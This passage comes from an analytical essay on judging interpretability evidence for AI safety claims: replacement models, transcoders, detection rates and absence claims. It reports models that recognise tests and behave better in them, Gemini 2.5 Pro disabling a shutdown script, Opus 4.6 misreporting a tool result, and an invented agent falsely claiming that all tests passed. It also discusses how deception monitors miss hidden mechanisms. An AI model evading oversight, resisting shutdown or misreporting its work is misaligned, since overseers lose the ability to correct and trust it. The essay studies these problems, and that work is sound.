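If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both shares should be about 0.5 and the score is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers whose mechanisms they already knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers of different sizes. Transformers built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

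They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying who receives an object. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations different even if both used the same algorithm. The researchers had also used those earlier studies to decide which parts of each network they could safely change, so the check wasn't fully independent.

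The formula also has a weakness. Suppose the variants of network A differ from each other by 0.1, those of network B differ by 0.5, and every variant of A differs from every variant of B by 0.3. Then $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0, so the score is a perfect 1 even though A is easy to tell apart from B. A judge should look at $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately.

The method also requires researchers to fix how detailed an interpretation must be before they can define a shared one. Every network is trivially an interpretation of itself, with each neuron as a variable, while an interpretation with only an input and an output fits every network that computes the same function. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level of detail, any two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation, so the test reduces to weak equivalence. They also describe a network that runs two others side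 by side and averages their outputs. If the outputs of those two always match, both are correct interpretations of the combined network, however differently they work.

A replacement model such as a transcoder could also get a high Congruity score with a false mechanism, because it learns to reproduce the activations that Congruity compares. The method is better suited to comparing networks that researchers trained separately, for example to decide whether an explanation of a small model is likely to hold for a larger one.

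### Networks whose mechanism is known

The most direct way to check a test is to apply it to a network whose mechanism researchers already know, such as one of Sun and Toneva's 600 transformers. They wrote the six programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to what attention and MLPs can do, so a compiler can convert the programs into transformer weights. Compiled weights look unnatural, so Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' method to train ordinary-looking transformers that respond to interventions as the compiled ones do.

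Such networks solve only artificial tasks. The test network in *Sparse Transformer* instead learned to write children's stories. It has five layers, and each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. Its neurons are much easier to interpret than usual. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether the neuron would be active on new text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Researchers can therefore check the features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder finds against these neurons.

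The transcoder and the autoencoder both had the right number of features and the right number active. Their cosine similarities with the true directions were 0.709 and 0.465, which are hard to interpret without a baseline. The layer's output has 256 dimensions, and among 8,192 random directions in that space, the closest to any given vector has an average cosine similarity of about 0.24 with it. On a scale where random directions score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the transcoder scores about 0.62 and the autoencoder about 0.30. The real baseline could be somewhat higher if the true directions are unevenly spread.

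The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of active features and the way the methods enforce sparsity, with three seeds for each version. The autoencoder's score stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder's was always at least 1.5 times as high. This is strong evidence that transcoders recover features better in this network, but weaker evidence about large language models, because the network is tiny and its MLPs already have the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

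A harder test would use a network with superposition. The same researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192, and each neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. A transcoder trained on the smaller layer would have to separate the sparse neurons again. But they would be a less reliable answer key, because the smaller layer imitates them imperfectly and might compute some things differently.

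### Untrained networks and planted faults

Controls can show whether a test rejects explanations that are certainly false. An untrained network can serve as a control, as in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, but a judge has to choose the right claim to test on it. A network with random weights still computes something, and a transcoder that reproduces that computation well may be faithful. However, an untrained network can't work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so a method that also finds this reasoning there would probably find it in any network.

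Other controls keep the trained network and change the explanation. In an intervention test, a judge can replace a feature's direction with a random one of the same length, or with the direction of an unrelated feature that is active on the same prompt. If these edits change the answer the same way, the original result is weak evidence about that feature. A judge can also build a replacement model known to be wrong, such as the lookup table for the XOR network, and check that the planned tests reject it.

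The audit of Opus 4.6 needs the opposite kind of control, because its main finding was that something was absent. Researchers could train a copy of the model to misreport tool results on purpose, then draw attribution graphs for its false reports in the same way. If those graphs showed deception-related features leading to the answer, the lack of such a path in the original graph would be good evidence against deception. If they showed only a precomputed answer, the method would have missed real deception.

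## Choosing the criteria that a safety claim requires

A replacement model rarely passes every test, but not every safety claim requires it to. A feature that reliably becomes active before the original network deceives someone can serve as an alarm, even if the replacement model gets every later step wrong. The same replacement model would be poor evidence about what caused the deception.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

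- **Association:** the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". Different safety claims also require evidence for different rungs.

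### A feature signals a danger

An alarm only requires a feature's activation to be associated with the behaviour it is meant to detect. Researchers compute that activation from the target network's activations, so the alarm can work even if the replacement model would have used the feature incorrectly. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a model's activations to detect hidden deceptive behaviour, which standard behavioural tests can miss.

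The judge needs to know the alarm's error rates. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, and a feature used as an alarm flags 90% of the dangerous transcripts and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged transcripts are dangerous. That may be acceptable if someone can check every flagged transcript, but not if the alarm automatically blocks the model.

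The error rates also have to hold where the alarm will be used. A feature that detects a danger in familiar text may miss it in new slang or another language, with no sign that it has failed. A judge should test the feature on unfamiliar and adversarial text, and compare it with a simple probe, which may work just as well. Replacement scores and the order of steps are irrelevant for this purpose.

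### A behaviour arises by a stated mechanism

The finding that Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 because of a precomputed answer is a claim of this kind. To support it, the replacement model's states must match the target network's at the steps the explanation names, interventions on the target network must have the predicted effects, and there must be evidence against rival mechanisms that would change the conclusion. Reconstruction error, process signatures and Jacobian similarity can help decide how much to trust the replacement model. The neurons within a step don't need to match if the explanation isn't about neurons.

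Joshi and colleagues warn that a successful intervention usually shows only that a component can change the behaviour. Other components might be able to change it too, and the behaviour might have occurred without this one. To explain why a model gave a false report on a particular occasion, researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is what the model would have reported if this component had been inactive.

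It is easier to find out why a neural network really behaved as it did than why a person did, because researchers can repeat the same run exactly and change one thing. They still have to decide what to hold fixed. If they inhibit a feature with attention frozen, they miss any effect the feature has by changing attention, so explaining the model's behavior usually requires letting attention change.

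Even careful explanations may need revision. Barez and colleagues describe one such case, in which researchers in 2023 explained the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave one that covered them.

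### A harmful mechanism is absent

It is much harder to show that a network lacks a harmful mechanism, because the network may have a mechanism that its replacement model lacks. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search the replacement model for a deception circuit and find none, they can conclude only that they didn't find one there. Barez and colleagues consider this far from a useful guarantee.

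Interventions are also less help than they are with a positive claim. Researchers could test the Texas features in the Dallas graph by changing them, but they can't do this with a feature they haven't found. A harmful mechanism could escape the search in several ways:

| Where the mechanism could be | Why researchers might miss it | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| In a step the replacement skips | An earlier feature supplies the same result | Cutting the handoff between layers in the target |
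| In the error nodes | They have no labels and no incoming edges | Measuring and altering the unexplained part |
| In the attention patterns | The graph treats them as fixed | Interventions with attention unfrozen |
| In deleted parts of the graph | Pruning keeps only the most influential nodes | Searching the full graph |
| In a feature with a harmless label | The label may not describe the feature's effects | Testing the feature in known cases of deception |
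| In runs nobody examined | Each graph covers one prompt | Monitoring many runs with a cheaper method |

A small unexplained error can still contain an important mechanism. Suppose labelled features contribute 9.9 to the score for 491 and 10.0 to the score for 492, while error nodes contribute 0.3 to 491 and nothing to 492. The model answers 491, which scores 10.2 against 10.0 for 492. The error nodes supply less than 3% of the winning score, but without them the model would have answered 492. A judge therefore has to compare the error with the margin between the two scores as well as the total. If the error is large enough to change the answer, the labelled features alone can't show that deception played no part.

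How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability that the mechanism is present before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would find it if it were. If the search never finds a mechanism that isn't there, then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

With $p=10\%$, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 7.2% if it can detect 30% of such mechanisms, and to 2.2% if it can detect 80%. Judging whether an attribution graph without deception features is weak or fairly strong evidence against such a mechanism therefore requires an estimate of $d$.

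Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting the mechanism in copies of the network and searching them in the same way. They need a good number of copies, because even if the search finds the mechanism in all of five, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Twenty successes out of twenty would raise that limit to 86%. Both figures assume that a planted mechanism is as hard to find as a natural one, which may be too optimistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers know the truth about hidden objectives only in planted cases. Barez and colleagues write that capable models might learn to hide information from published methods.

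It also matters whether a claim covers one run ("no deception caused this report") or every run the model could ever have ("this model has no deceptive mechanism"). Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort. If a mechanism is active in one run out of 1,000, researchers who draw graphs for 100 random runs have a 90% chance of never seeing it active. Broad claims of absence therefore require a monitor that can check many runs with little effort, with graphs reserved for the suspicious ones.

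Explaining the target network directly, in terms of its own neurons, would avoid part of the problem, because the explanation could not contain a mechanism that only a replacement model had learned. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's MLP neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. But an explanation based on them could still leave out attention, describe a neuron wrongly or miss the runs that matter.

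Developers do make broad absence claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have unknown severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of the arguments.

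Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a search covered, for example that researchers found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. The evidence can support this claim, though it is less reassuring than "no deception circuit exists". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who believe a tool reveals a model's true thoughts will clear the model if the tool produces no damning explanation.

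### The model will behave well in new conditions

If testers can create the new conditions, they should test the target network itself. A replacement model is useful for finding inputs on which the target might fail. For this use, it must agree with the target on unfamiliar inputs, so its agreement on ordinary text is irrelevant.

Some conditions are hard to create because the model may recognise them as artificial. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often identified the situation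 as a test. Apollo said that its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

These cases require evidence about the mechanism, because behaviour in tests no longer indicates behaviour elsewhere. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 helped because it changed an internal state that made tests different from real use. But subtracting a direction can also have other effects, so the 8% figure isn't a reliable forecast of how often the model would misbehave after release.

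### An edit removed a behaviour

Suppose researchers use a replacement model to find the features behind a harmful behaviour, and then change the target network's weights to remove that behaviour. The edit worked if the network no longer misbehaves, even if the replacement model led them to the right weights through a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

The test has to include paraphrases, adversarial prompts and unrelated tasks that the edit might have damaged. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that edited models revert to their old answers when someone rephrases the question. Barez and colleagues describe another possible failure, in which researchers report completely removing a deceptive circuit, but a backup pathway takes over.

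Researchers can't rule this out with the old replacement model, because its training data came from the unedited network. They should train a new one, or at least check that the old one still reconstructs the edited network's activations. To claim that the mechanism is gone, and not only the behaviour, they also need all the evidence that an absence claim requires.

| Safety claim | Necessary | Useful | Irrelevant |
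|---|---|---|---|
| A feature signals a danger | Rates of missed and false alarms, including on unfamiliar and adversarial text | Stability under paraphrase, comparison with a simple probe | Replacement score, order of steps, shared architecture |
| A behaviour arises by a stated mechanism | Matching states at the named steps, interventions on the target, tests against rival mechanisms | Reconstruction error, process signatures, Jacobian similarity, replacements of different designs | Matching neurons within a step |
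| A harmful mechanism is absent | Detection rate for planted mechanisms, size of the unexplained part, interventions on the target, coverage of the relevant runs | Methods that don't use the replacement, such as reading neurons | Exact match of the local replacement model |
| The model will behave well in new conditions | Tests of the target in those conditions, or evidence about its mechanism if nobody can create them | Shared errors, agreement between target and replacement on unfamiliar inputs | Agreement on ordinary text |
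| An edit removed a behaviour | Tests of the edited network with paraphrases, adversarial prompts and unrelated tasks | A new replacement model, a search for backup pathways | How well the old replacement matched the unedited network |

### How strict to be

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic faithfulness is valuable in itself or only for what it helps them do. Olah takes the strictest view and considers faithfulness central to why anyone should care about mechanistic interpretability. For Olah, the field's great promise is explanations that people can trust, and a replacement with the wrong mechanism may behave differently as soon as the inputs change. Olah treats a lack of simplicity as a separate problem. If a transcoder describes one curved structure with hundreds of separate features, the description is tedious to read but can still be true, whereas a false mechanism misleads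 the reader even if it is simple. Olah also thinks that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, so this view doesn't require a perfect match.

In the discussion of cross-layer transcoders that skip steps, one researcher took a less strict view, suggesting that faithfulness is about behaviour on new inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than that, since two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school. The researcher didn't want to argue about definitions, but cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs.

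A strong argument supports this position. If two mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in every situation, as in the multiplication example, it's hard to see how choosing the wrong one could hurt anybody. Even the question of whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive matters largely because a deceptive model would act differently on other occasions.

A person who cares only about how the network behaves on new inputs still has reason to check the mechanism, though not every detail of it. Nobody can test every input, and evidence about the mechanism helps to predict behaviour on the untested ones. Someone who wants to edit the network also needs to know which steps it uses.

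In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models chosen so that success would be progress towards a safety goal. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but learned little about whether the tools were useful, because nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

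Their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good argument for simple methods. While solving mathematical problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers wanted to know whether this was misalignment or had a harmless cause, as Anthropic did with the false tool report. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This answered the question well enough for their purposes, and they didn't need to build a replacement model.

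Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of them and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce that success but fail at the real goal. A detector of certain phrases would do as well on this benchmark as a detector of deception, so a perfect score is little evidence of which one the researchers have.

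This rebuttal is convincing for any claim that extends beyond the test. But it doesn't justify applying Olah's standard to every use, because the alternatives worth excluding depend on the claim. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that different tasks need different strengths of identification. A yes-or-no classifier can work even if its features are linear mixtures of the network's real concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the relevant concept from the others. They also concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Nanda and colleagues accept successful predictions from an explanation as a proxy task, and a well-chosen prediction can exclude a rival mechanism.

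In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing networks into understandable parts, but now puts more weight on work that could help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. The team's new priorities include monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Monitoring can succeed without a faithful replacement model, but finding causes requires evidence about mechanisms.

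### What Anthropic checked in Opus 4.6

Anthropic used interpretability tools for both purposes in its assessment of Opus 4.6. To monitor training, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress, and tracked these features in a fraction of the training transcripts. A Claude model then filtered the flagged transcripts.

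One class of evaluation-awareness features was active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These activations led the researchers to several kinds of training environment that made the model suspect it was being tested. One of these environments was meant to teach the model not to become increasingly sycophantic in long, emotional conversations.

These were sensible checks for an alarm. The researchers confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable when they moved the autoencoder between training snapshots, and they separated genuine activations from spurious ones. They did not report the rate of missed cases, so the true frequency could be higher than one in 1,000. The alarms were easy to confirm because the suspicion was usually explicit in the model's output, and the same features may be less reliable when the suspicion is unstated.

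The conclusion about the false tool report needed more, but Anthropic reported no reconstruction error, replacement score or intervention for the graph behind it. Its additional checks used two other methods:

- An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words, described the text after "491" as a deceptive response.
- Researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

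Both checks support Anthropic's finding that the model recognised its report as false after making it, but neither tests what caused the report. The natural language autoencoder later gave some evidence of the precomputed answer, but also without an intervention. The graph is therefore good reason to suspect a harmless cause, but it would have been a poor reason to stop investigating if much had depended on knowing the cause. Anthropic's overall assessment also drew on behavioural audits, a review of training data and outside testing.

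### A worked judgement

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent tells its user that every software test passed, although one failed. The developer draws an attribution graph and claims that the agent misread the test log and that no mechanism for concealing failures contributed. Before looking at the evidence, the judge decides to accept the claim about concealment only if the chance that concealment contributed is below 1%.

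The sentence contains two claims. That the agent misread the log is a claim about a mechanism, and that concealment played no part is an absence claim about this incident. The relevant states are what the agent read in the log, any activity related to concealment, and the report. The developer runs these checks, using 40 rewordings of the task in which the false report also occurs:

| Check | Result |
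|---|---|
| Replace the misread state with the state from a correctly read log | The agent reports the failure in 36 of 40 cases |
| Make an equally large change in an unrelated direction | It reports the failure in 2 of 40 cases |
| Inhibit the known concealment features before it reads the log | It still gives the false report in 39 of 40 cases |
| Draw graphs for 20 agents trained to conceal failures | The method finds the concealment in 14 |
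| Draw graphs for 20 agents trained only to misread logs | The method wrongly finds concealment in 1 |

The judge accepts that the misreading caused the report because correcting the misreading usually corrects the report, while an unrelated change of the same size rarely does. Concealment could still have caused the misreading. Inhibiting the known concealment features makes this less likely, but the agent might use others that the developer hasn't found.

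For the absence claim, the judge starts with a 10% chance that concealment contributed, or odds of 1 to 9. The method misses concealment in 30% of the planted cases and correctly finds none in 95% of the others. The clean graph changes the odds to

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.30}{0.95}\approx0.035$$

which is a probability of 3.4%. The judge leaves the inhibition test out of this calculation, because nobody has measured how often it would miss unknown concealment features. The claim doesn't yet meet the 1% limit.

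The developer then runs a test that doesn't use the replacement model. The agent gets logs that are impossible to misread and a strong incentive to hide failures. It reports every failure, as do 4 of the 20 agents trained to conceal failures and all 20 that only misread logs. If this test is independent of the graph, it multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.2 and lowers the probability to 0.7%, which is below the limit.

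But the two tests may not be independent. The developer finds that the second test also missed 3 of the 6 concealing agents that the graph missed. For an agent with a clean graph, the second test therefore misses concealment about half the time rather than a fifth of the time. The probability is then 1.7%, but this figure is very uncertain because it relies on only 6 agents.

The judge accepts the first half of the developer's claim and rejects the second as it stands. The developer may instead write that the agent misread the log and that two methods found no sign of concealment in this incident, although one missed 6 of 20 planted cases and the other missed 4. To get below 1%, the developer would need a method that finds the kind of concealment both methods miss.
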